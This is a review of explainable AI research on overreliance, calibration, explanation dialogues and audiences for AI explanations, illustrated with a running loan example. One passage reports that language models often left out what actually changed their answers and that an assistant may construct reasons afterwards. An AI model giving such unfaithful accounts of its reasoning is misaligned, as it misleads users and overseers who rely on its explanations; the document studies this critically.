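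In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, with or without explanations. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, as in the loan officer example, and to do better than the person alone when the person was better. An earlier meta-analysis, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

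### Newer experiments

More recent experiments mostly use explanations written by language models, which are more fluent than a list of highlighted words. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, which judged three quarters of the listings correctly. With explanations, they followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them, a statistically significant increase. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that may be due to chance.

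These percentages are not Schemmer's ratios, because participants did not answer before seeing the advice, and some would have given the same answer without it. But the result resembles the loan example. Explanations raised overall accuracy, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Even the most accurate group got 66.9% of its decisions right, so every group would have done better on average by always following the model. When people overrode it, they were wrong more than twice as often as right.

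Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photos and one on its specifications. When the verdicts agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they might also have shared its mistakes. Disagreement between the verdicts could have served as a warning, but seeing it made no difference to people's decisions.

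In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. Participants followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came when its predictions were wrong.

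Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising as the language became more persuasive, but it seemed to level off or drop with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. So an explanation can increase overreliance without extremely persuasive language. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, but 20 rounds of this feedback apparently didn't teach them when to disregard an explanation.

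The effect can be larger in medicine, at least for lay people. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports an experiment in which a language model's explanations improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that results depend on the task. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, given as either text or a heat map.

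| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

A second experiment gave five groups of 20 students harder puzzles and an AI that was right on six out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. An earlier abstract by Cohen and colleagues claimed that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes in these puzzles. The revised paper drops this claim and reports that the differences in recovery between the groups narrowly missed statistical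 significance (p = 0.055). With such small groups, the experiment does not show that explanations cause this harm, but it gives little reason to rule it out.

In the third experiment, eighty students answered LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right and were the only group to do better than the AI. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right. The students who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and also answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%).

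Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Explanations and other interventions improved calibration in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so we know much less about how experienced loan officers or doctors would respond.

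### Do explanations help when people can check the answer?

One proposed reason for these results is that an explanation improves calibration only if it helps people check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld defended this view in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), arguing that explanations rarely enable people to outperform the AI because few make checking possible.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) provides good evidence for part of this view. In its experiments, a simulated AI told people which exit a maze led to, sometimes with an explanation such as a highlighted route. In a large maze, finding the exit takes a long time, but following a highlighted route to see whether it runs into a wall takes little. Across five experiments with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation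 was to use and how much money was at stake. People seemed to check the AI's answer when the benefit was worth the effort.

Most explanations in XAI describe the model rather than the case, unlike a route through a maze. The visible weights in the apartment experiments showed how the model had reached its price, but people needed to notice that one apartment had a strange layout. Mishra and colleagues account for their results in a similar way, saying that their explanations and separate verdicts told people more about how the system had reached its advice but gave them no further evidence about the car.

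When a loan officer decides on an application, nobody can check whether the applicant will repay, so no explanation can let the officer fully check the model's prediction. But if an explanation shows that the score depends mainly on the income field, the officer can compare the entry with the applicant's payslip and find a typing error. On this account, we should expect explanations to help officers find errors in the data more than errors in what the model has learned.

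In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a language model. The model's responses were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. We would expect this pattern if links let some people check the answer and explanations mostly just sounded convincing.

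Some of the explanations in this experiment contradicted themselves, and people relied less on wrong answers that came with these explanations. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions might have made people suspicious. People also have to make the effort to check, and Kim and colleagues cite another study of search with a language model in which people rarely clicked on the links.

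The table compares the tasks in the earlier experiments by how often people followed correct advice and how often they answered correctly despite wrong advice, without and with explanations. The studies measured these rates in different ways, so it is better to compare the changes than the levels.

| Task | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 29.6% → 38.9% | 71.9% → 69.5% |
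| Used-car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| LSAT questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

Only the LSAT questions show a clear improvement in both columns, and they are also the easiest of the three to check. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in the text. An argument for a wrong answer must contain an error, and a careful reader can check each step against the passage. Highlighted words do not show whether a hotel guest was lying, and a description of a car's scratches does not establish what it is worth. The visual puzzles also fit this pattern reasonably well, since their solutions can in principle be checked, but the reader has to translate sentences about rows and shapes back into a picture.

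However, one result from the LSAT experiment does not fit this account well. Another group of students saw explanations written by human experts and got only 55.5% right, though these explanations were presumably about as easy to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the tasks, including the quality of the explanations and the abilities of the models. Their experiments cannot separate these factors, because the puzzles and the LSAT questions differed in all of them.

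Researchers may also decide after the fact that an explanation was checkable because it helped. The used-car explanations mentioned rust, mileage and equipment, which participants could verify in the listing, so someone who expected those explanations to help could have called them checkable too. To test the proposal, researchers would have to measure beforehand how long people take to check an answer with each explanation, and how often they get it right. The maze experiments come closest because they deliberately varied the effort of checking, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The account therefore has decent support as an explanation of why people fail to catch errors, but we cannot yet use it to predict which explanations will work in a hospital or a bank.

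### Confidence scores and deciding first

If explanations often fail to show when advice is wrong, the system could instead show how likely its advice is to be right. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier work from 2024, in which information about a model's uncertainty led to better decisions than its prediction alone. When Cohen and colleagues gave students visual puzzles, those who saw probabilities were the most accurate group (60.5%), but they were not significantly more accurate than the other groups that had the AI's help.

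Probabilities are useful only if they are low when the model is likely to be wrong. In the LSAT experiment, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who saw the probabilities got 47.0% right, slightly fewer than those who saw only the AI's answers. An explanation may be more useful in such cases, since a reader can find a bad argument even when the model gives the answer a high probability.

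A lender could also use the probabilities to decide which applications an officer should review. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzles would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and kept the student's answer otherwise. They worked this out afterwards from the answers of the students who had seen probabilities, and did not test the policy on new people. Under such a policy, nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes.

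Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs they called cognitive forcing. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental tasks.

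Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can lead to underreliance, because people may defend an answer once they have given it. In the first puzzle experiment of Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Holding on to an answer more often when confident is sensible only if confident people are usually right. In the hotel-review experiment, where everyone decided first, people who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice most of the time.

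In the loan example, suppose the officer works without explanations but has to decide before seeing the model's advice, and becomes ten percentage points less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. The officer would then adopt right advice 18 times instead of 21 and resist wrong advice five times instead of four, so 78 decisions would be right instead of 80. A forced first decision improves calibration only if it makes the officer more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice.

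Simple warnings may also help. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025) in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve calibration. Other interventions reduced overreliance but made people slower.

A system could also adapt its explanations to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations that support the AI's answer when trust is low and explanations that argue against it when trust is high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Unlike a fixed explanation, this approach can either raise or lower reliance as needed. But low trust is sometimes warranted, and a supporting explanation shown then may lead the user to dismiss a justified doubt.

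## Explanation as an exchange between two parties

Most people in the experiments above saw a finished explanation and could not reply to it. A loan officer who doesn't follow a colleague's explanation asks another question, and the colleague tries again. Many researchers want AI systems to explain themselves this way, as one explainer talking with one explainee. The idea draws on decades of research into how people explain things to each other.

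### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. The survey deals mainly with everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and it has four main findings.

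People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of another outcome they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. Knowing the foil helps to choose between counterfactual explanations when several are true, as they were for the applicant with a missed payment and a new job. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused this loan but approved one for a brother, who had also missed a payment and had been in his job for years. The applicant's new job explains the difference. If the applicant asks instead about a friend who was approved with a new job and no missed payments, the answer is the missed payment.

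*Explainable AI* (2017), a workshop paper by Miller and two colleagues, points out that "why this rather than that?" is often easier to answer than a plain "why?", because the explainer only has to find the difference between two cases, not every cause. But people often leave the foil (the "that") unstated, so the explainer has to guess it or ask.

People also expect the explainer to select one or two causes, and rarely want all of them. Biases influence the selection, so the selected cause is not necessarily the one that contributed most.

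Statistics make poor explanations on their own. An applicant who hears that people with new jobs default more often will probably want to know why, and might be satisfied to hear that new employees are the first to lose their jobs in a downturn. But a credit model learns only that new jobs and defaults are correlated. If the lender adds the reason to make the explanation more satisfying, it is no longer faithful to the model.

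Finally, explanations are part of a social interaction, and the explainer fits them to what the explainee seems to know already. People can do this fairly well. *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024) found that explainers formed clear ideas of what the explainee knew, did not know, and was interested in.

Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a formula from earlier work on self-explaining systems that expresses this last finding:

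M, B + X ⊨ T

M is the explainee's idea of how the system works, B is what the explainee believes about the situation, T is what puzzles them, and X is the explanation. The symbol ⊨ means "implies". T does not follow from M and B alone, and X supplies what is missing. Suppose an applicant knows the points table and expects 30 points, 20 to start with and 10 for a new job. The applicant cannot make sense of the refusal until the lender adds that its records show a missed payment, which brings the total to 55. If the applicant was sure every payment had arrived on time, X has to replace that belief rather than add to it. The same X would explain much less to someone who has never seen the points table.

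### A protocol for explanation dialogues

The formula covers a single message. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, worked out rules for a whole conversation. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from interviews by journalists, chatbot logs, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and Supreme Court transcripts, and labelled each part by hand as a question, an explanation, an argument and so on. They then turned the patterns they found into a protocol with two roles, a questioner (the explainee) and an explainer:

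1. The questioner asks something, or the explainer offers an explanation unprompted.
2. If the question is unclear, the explainer asks what the questioner means. Otherwise the explainer answers it.
3. The questioner acknowledges the explanation or asks a follow-up question, and the explainer then explains further. This can happen several times.
4. The questioner may challenge the explanation, which opens an argument within the dialogue. The explainer concedes the point, disputes it or explains further.
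5. The argument ends when the explainer has conceded or disputed the point. The dialogue as a whole can end after an explanation or an acknowledgement, and a question about a new topic starts another one.

To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements and actions, predicted where the opponent would build next, and explained its predictions in a chat window. In one dialogue, the program predicted that the opponent would extend a route to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, and the program predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston because the opponent had looked at it repeatedly. The player said the opponent was heading for El Paso instead. The program acknowledged that the opponent was now looking at El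 Paso and predicted a route there.

Of the 101 dialogues in these games, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke its rules on taking turns, for example when a player asked a question and then started an argument without waiting for the answer. The result is less impressive because only the players could depart from the protocol. A hidden researcher wrote the program's messages and had instructions to follow it.

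The experiment also did not test whether anyone understood the explanations. An older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes a stage in which the explainer checks that the explanation has succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no separate stage like this in their data and left it out, so a dialogue in their protocol can end without any sign that the questioner understood the explanation. This is realistic, since most of the dialogues they collected ended that way, but a system that copies how people usually talk will also fail to check whether the user understood.

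They also found that arguments were common in most of the conversations between people but rare in those with chatbots. This should worry anyone who hopes that users will correct an AI system by arguing with it.

### Building an explanation together

A more ambitious proposal gives the explainee a larger role. In *Social Explainable AI*, the report of a meeting of researchers from several disciplines, Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023) object that current systems only deliver explanations. Some systems adapt to the user, but the explainee remains passive because these systems typically sort people into groups, such as experts and novices, before the conversation starts. A system that has classified a loan officer as an expert will keep using technical terms even if the officer is obviously confused.

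On the alternative view, called co-construction, the explainer and explainee produce the explanation together. The explainer gives a small part of it, watches how the explainee reacts (which researchers call "monitoring"), and decides what to do next. If the explainee looks confused, the explainer can repeat the point, correct a misunderstanding, draw a picture or try a different approach. Researchers call this help "scaffolding" if it lets the explainee take a step that would otherwise be too hard and the explainer withdraws it once it is no longer needed.

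This requires the explainer to keep track of what the explainee seems to understand and what they need to understand, both of which change during the conversation. An applicant may first ask why the lender refused the loan. After hearing about the new job, the applicant may realise that it is more useful to ask whether to wait six months and apply again. The lender could not have prepared the right explanation in advance, because the applicant did not yet know what to ask.

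There is good evidence that monitoring helps people work together. In an experiment by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. However, the task did not involve explaining a decision, and both partners were human. The idea of a system that adapts to the listener is older than current XAI. Madumal and colleagues mention EDGE, a program from the early 1990s that used the conversation to update its model of what the user knew.

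A system that co-constructs explanations would have to recognise when the explainee understands, and people are unreliable judges of their own understanding. In the credit experiment by Chromik and colleagues, online participants remained confident that they understood the model until they saw their test results. Such people would presumably nod and say that everything was clear, and a system that relied on these signals would stop explaining too early. To avoid this, the system would sometimes have to ask the explainee to predict what the model will do in a new case.

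### A conversational assistant and a dashboard

Even a simple form of dialogue might help. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites a study in which specialists understood a model's mistakes better after several explanations in sequence than after a single one. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether getting such explanations through a conversation also helps.

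They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw eleven facts about each applicant, made a decision, and could change it after they saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for trying out altered applications. They did this in different ways:

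- The dashboard group switched between the explanations with tabs.
- A second group had an assistant that offered questions as buttons and menus.
- A third group had the same assistant, but it also referred to the three facts that the participant had given as the main reasons for the first decision.
- The last group could type any question to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

The last two columns of the table use the ratios from the previous section, which measure how often people who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its correct advice and resisted its wrong advice.

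| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct decisions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Assistant with buttons | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Assistant that used the person's reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four groups with explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less often than the group without them. The people who talked to GPT-4 resisted it significantly less often than those who used the dashboard, and gave up a correct answer almost every time the AI contradicted it. The conversations also took much longer than the dashboard and did not clearly improve accuracy, since the differences between groups in correct decisions were not significant. Every group would have done better on average by always following the AI.

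The abstract reports that conversation led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who saw explanations did find the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice, except in the GPT-4 group, where the difference was not significant. How reliable people thought the AI was and how much they trusted it in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

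He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three facts that mattered most to a participant's decision with the facts that had the largest Shapley values. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups with explanations. The measure is questionable, because a participant who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. But participants in the GPT-4 group rarely stuck to their own decision when the AI disagreed, so disagreement probably doesn't explain the group's low score.

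He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. The result is a strong reason not to assume that a better conversation leads to better decisions, although the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's self-reliance figure is based on at most three. The experiment is a weaker test of co-construction, because the assistants mostly waited for questions and did not check what people had understood. The third group's assistant came closest to fitting its explanations to the person, but it did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary buttons.

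### Chatbots that explain themselves

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) accept that people increasingly get explanations from chatbots, but argue that researchers still treat conversation as a way to deliver a finished explanation. In their view, timing, tone and what the two parties said earlier are part of the explanation. They support this with three scenarios, partly based on earlier studies, rather than an experiment.

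In one example, a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives the same correct explanation each time. The student is confused about which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would have noticed the pattern and tried something else. In another, an app that tracks the symptoms of Margaret, a 72-year-old woman, tells her it has found something to discuss with her doctor. When she asks what the concern is, the app gives her a list of blood pressure readings and scores. She doesn't understand them, and she says nothing at her next appointment.

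The third scenario shows that a listener may be unable to tell whether a well-fitted explanation is true. A man asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It answers that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors, so it chose family-friendly parks. The explanation is short, selective and fitted to the listener, as Miller's findings suggest it should be. But the man cannot tell whether his preferences actually led to the recommendation or whether the assistant constructed the reason afterwards from what he had said. In the hint experiments described earlier, language models often left out what changed their answer, so he has reason to doubt the explanation. A chatbot that can refer back to what the user has said can make an unfaithful explanation more convincing.

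### What the two-party model assumes

The research in this section describes or tests explanation under four simplifying assumptions, though not every study makes all of them:

- **There is one explainee.** In 145 of the dialogues that Madumal and colleagues collected, one person explained something to several others, and another 50 came from Reddit sessions with many participants. That is about half of their data, but their protocol has only two roles. In a courtroom, a judge also hears the answers to the other judges' questions.
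- **Both parties want the same thing.** Främling and colleagues say that the partners need to agree on a goal and keep to it. A lender may want the applicant to accept the refusal, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge it.
- **Nobody else's information is at stake.** In Ticket to Ride, the program helped the player by revealing where the opponent was looking. The applicant who asks why a brother got a loan cannot get a full answer unless the lender discloses something about the brother's finances.
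- **The explanation goes no further.** Margaret's app failed partly because she was supposed to pass its message on to her doctor. Even if she had understood every word, she might not have been able to repeat it.

These assumptions are reasonable for someone who wants to know why a music service recommended a song, or for a developer debugging alone. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) argue that the assumptions rarely hold when the stakes are high, because most consequential systems belong to organisations where teams make decisions together. Their example is an engineer deciding how much cloud computing capacity a company should rent. Too little could crash the company's services, and too much wastes money. An AI recommends an amount and explains it with data on past use. The engineer may understand the explanation perfectly and still hesitate, because other teams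 depend on the decision and will hold the engineer responsible if it goes wrong. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that seeing what colleagues think of the recommendation might help.

Several other authors agree that research has concentrated on pairs of one user and one system. Naiseh, Webb and colleagues, in *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, say that much of it focuses on one-to-one interaction. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) describes the standard scenario in research on counterfactuals as a one-way message from a system to a user. Atf and Lewis note that groups of people in organisations use many important AI systems.

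None of these works counts how many studies have only one explainee, and no review seems to do so. The closest is *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), which sorts 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types, including pairs and larger groups. But those papers are about teamwork rather than explanation, and the review left out studies that did not call their subject a human-AI team. Those who claim that XAI is mostly two-party are therefore relying on their own reading of the literature. Their claim fits the experiments described so far, nearly all of which tested people one at a time, but those experiments were not chosen as a representative sample.

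### Are larger settings just several pairs?

A defender of the two-party model can reply that a setting with more parties is only several two-party exchanges. The lender explains the score to the loan officer, the refusal to the applicant and the model as a whole to the regulator. Their needs differ, but each exchange still has one explainer and one explainee, so Miller's findings apply to all three exchanges.

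Many researchers who consider several audiences already work this way. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) suggests that a system could generate one explanation for the user and another for a regulator. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) aims to present the same evidence differently to different audiences, since a patient needs plain language that isn't alarming, while a data scientist wants to know how the model behaves.

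The reply is partly right, because an explanation for a group still fails if the individual members don't understand it. This view also makes the designer's job easier because, in terms of the formula above, the designer can solve separately for an X₁ that works for the first person, an X₂ that works for the second, and so on.

But they are separate only if X₁ affects only the first person. Once people talk, the second person may have both X₁ and X₂. The reply therefore fails if explanations leak information, conflict with one another, get passed on, or change a discussion.

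The points table shows how a leak can occur even if every letter is harmless in itself. Suppose the lender wants to keep its rule secret and sends each refused applicant one counterfactual:

| The applicant's risk factors | What would have led to approval |
|---|---|
| Missed payment, new job | A year in the job |
| Missed payment, high debts | Lower debts |
| Missed payment, high debts, new job | No missed payment |

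Each letter reveals one kind of applicant that the lender would accept. Applicants who compare all three letters can work out the whole rule if they assume that these are the only factors and that a risk factor never helps. The lender accepts everyone without a missed payment, and accepts people with a missed payment only if they have neither high debts nor a new job. No single letter reveals the whole rule, so the lender would not discover the problem by checking the letters one at a time. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* makes the related point that explanations in security systems also have to be judged by what they could reveal to the wrong person.

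Explanations can seem to conflict even when all of them are true. The loan officer's screen might show that the missed payment contributed most to the score, while the applicant's letter mentions only the new job. If the applicant phones the officer, one of them will probably think the other has been misinformed. Främling and colleagues therefore require that explanations not seem contradictory to two people in the same group who talk to each other.

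An explanation that suits the person who receives it from the system may not suit the person it is passed on to. If the system gives the officer a list of Shapley values, the officer has to put them into terms the applicant can understand, and may get them wrong or leave out the part the applicant needs. The exchange between the system and the officer could fully succeed by the standards of the two-party model and still leave the applicant no better off.

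There is less evidence that explanations change discussions. Naiseh and colleagues argue that an explanation can cause tension in a group if it contradicts some of the members, but they present no experiment. *Better Together?* (2024) gave explanations of an AI system to novices, some alone and some in focus groups. The individuals generally did better on the study's tasks, while the groups covered other aspects of understanding. This suggests that a group does not respond to an explanation as separate readers would, although people might do worse on many tasks in a focus group, with or without AI.

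One could still defend the reply by making the other people part of each exchange. Before sending a letter, the lender could check what it reveals when combined with earlier letters and whether it seems to contradict what the officer sees. This might work well, but the designer would have to consider everyone at once and would lose the advantage of solving each problem separately.

Researchers could test whether designers need to consider contact between users by giving the same explanations to people who can contact each other and to people who cannot. They could then compare what the two groups understand, how they decide and what they find out about others. If contact made no difference, designers could safely treat a larger setting as a set of separate pairs, each with one user and one system.

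## People affected by a decision who do not use the system

Loan applicants, patients and defendants rarely see the system that helps to decide their case. Someone else, such as a loan officer, tells them the result, and that person or their employer may want them to accept it. An explanation that works well for the system's user can therefore be unhelpful to the person affected by the decision.

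### One refusal and three audiences

Suppose the lender's neural network gives an applicant a score of 55, and the lender refuses anyone with 50 or more. The average score is 31. An explanation program divides the difference of 24 points among the inputs and shows the loan officer these Shapley values:

| Input | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Missed payment | +18 |
| New job | +7 |
| Debts | +3 |
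| Income | −4 |

The officer has to decide whether to follow the score. The table may show which entry is worth checking, but the officer also needs to know how often the model is wrong about similar applicants. The applicant needs to know which personal data the lender used, whether they are correct, whether an appeal could succeed, and perhaps how to get a loan next year. The regulator needs to compare many decisions. If the model refused reliable women more often than equally reliable men, only that comparison would show it, because every refusal letter could still describe its own case correctly.

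Researchers have drawn up many lists of what different groups need from AI explanations, and Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) review several in *Explainable AI*, an interview study. According to Hind and colleagues, decision-makers need explanations that build trust and perhaps improve their later decisions, affected people need to find out whether they were treated fairly, and regulators need to know that decisions are fair and safe. IBM has built a demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. Hoffman and colleagues consider many of these lists speculative, because few researchers have asked the people concerned.

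### What the officer passes on

The applicant in our example never sees the table. The officer phones and explains that the new job counted against the application, because new employees are often the first to lose their jobs. This explanation is easy to understand, but it leaves out the missed payment, which added more than twice as many points. The reason about losing jobs came from the officer, not the model. The officer also doesn't tell the applicant that the numbers are comparisons with an average applicant, or that the model might be wrong.

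Not telling an applicant about a missed payment does most harm if the payment is an error in the lender's records. The applicant may have a bank statement, which nobody at the lender has seen, showing that the payment arrived on time. But applicants cannot correct an entry they have never heard about. The lender and the applicant therefore each need information from the other.

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems, and 13 of them talked about what other people needed to understand. One described having to give a commander a result while admitting, "I do not really know how this answer came out". This participant would change the inputs to see what mattered, compare the result with a separate analysis, or not use the tool. A loan officer with a few minutes per application can do little of this.

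The intermediary may not receive all the information needed to explain a decision. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, whereas the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. A doctor who receives only performance figures will struggle to tell a patient what the result means for them.

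An intermediary can also protect the affected person from wrong advice. In the diagnosis experiment described earlier, fluent explanations of wrong advice misled lay people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that the same kind of explanations did not reduce physicians' accuracy, though medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. A patient who hears the explanation from an experienced doctor may therefore get less of it but also be less likely to believe a mistake.

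### Sorting people by role, knowledge and goal

Developers who design explanations for several audiences need a way to tell those audiences apart. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticises the two usual ways. Some researchers sort people by role, but a category such as "model consumers" includes both doctors and patients, who need different explanations. Others rank people from novice to expert, which ignores what people know from experience.

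Suresh and colleagues instead separate what people know from what they need. They distinguish three types of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge comes from long education and is the sort of thing found in textbooks.
- Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply formal knowledge, for example with a software tool.
- Personal knowledge comes from a person's own life and culture, and is difficult to write down.

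Each of the three types of knowledge can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider physical and social setting, which makes nine combinations. Our applicant may know nothing about machine learning but remember making the payment, which is personal knowledge about the subject of the data. The applicant may also know from experience that banks used to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods. This applicant would be at the bottom of a scale from novice to expert, despite knowing something important that the lender does not.

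This framework divides people's needs into three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that serve them, and immediate tasks. The applicant's goal might be to contest the refusal. One objective would be to find out whether the lender relied on wrong data, and a task would be to check which entries raised the score. Separating needs from knowledge helps because people who know different things may have the same need. An auditor may know much less about machine learning than a developer but want to inspect individual cases just as closely.

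Hoffman and colleagues expected different groups to need different explanations, but found in interviews that this was true only to a limited extent. All but two participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things. Many asked about the data behind a system, or wanted to talk to the engineers who had built it. Only three explicitly said they wanted explanations of how the AI works. But all the participants had postgraduate degrees and professional experience of AI, so we can learn little from these interviews about loan applicants, who usually cannot talk to a system's engineers.

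Both frameworks mostly describe one person or role at a time. Suresh and colleagues mention that doctors have to justify recommendations to patients, who may want to explain them to their families. Hoffman and colleagues include the need to explain a system to others in their "Playbook" for developers. A developer who follows either framework will learn what the officer and the applicant each need, but will find less guidance on how much of an explanation will remain after the officer retells it, or what to do if the officer and the applicant want opposite things.

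### The same numbers in three wordings

One way to avoid a bad retelling is to write a separate explanation for each audience from the same evidence. *Who Are You Explaining To?* presents a system called XstrAI that does this for clinicians, patients and data scientists. It works as follows:

1. A fixed record of the case contains the prediction, the input values, the Shapley values and rules about what the text may claim. All three audiences' texts come from this record.
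2. A language model plans the text for one audience, including the order of the factors, the tone and any warnings.
3. The same or another language model writes the text.
4. A reviewing model checks the text against the record and can send it back up to twice.

In one stroke case, the reviewer caught a serious mistake in a draft for a patient. The draft listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the patient's score.

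The researchers tested XstrAI on two models, one that predicted diabetes with 68% accuracy and one that predicted stroke with 77% accuracy. Three other language models, from different families than those in XstrAI, evaluated the texts for 208 cases. They always identified the intended audience correctly, but this is not a very demanding test, since only a text for data scientists is likely to discuss attribution values in detail. They also ranked XstrAI's texts against those of simpler systems. XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians, although the rankings agreed much less for clinicians. For data scientists, it came third, behind two systems that each used a single prompt naming the audience.

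The table shows how closely the texts followed the record, based on the factors another language model extracted from them. It also shows average ratings from 15 people, five for each audience, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Clinician | Patient | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 151 | 162 | 232 |
| Agreement on direction | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement on order | 99% | 79% | 99% |
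| "I understood the factors" | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Usefulness | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Trust | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

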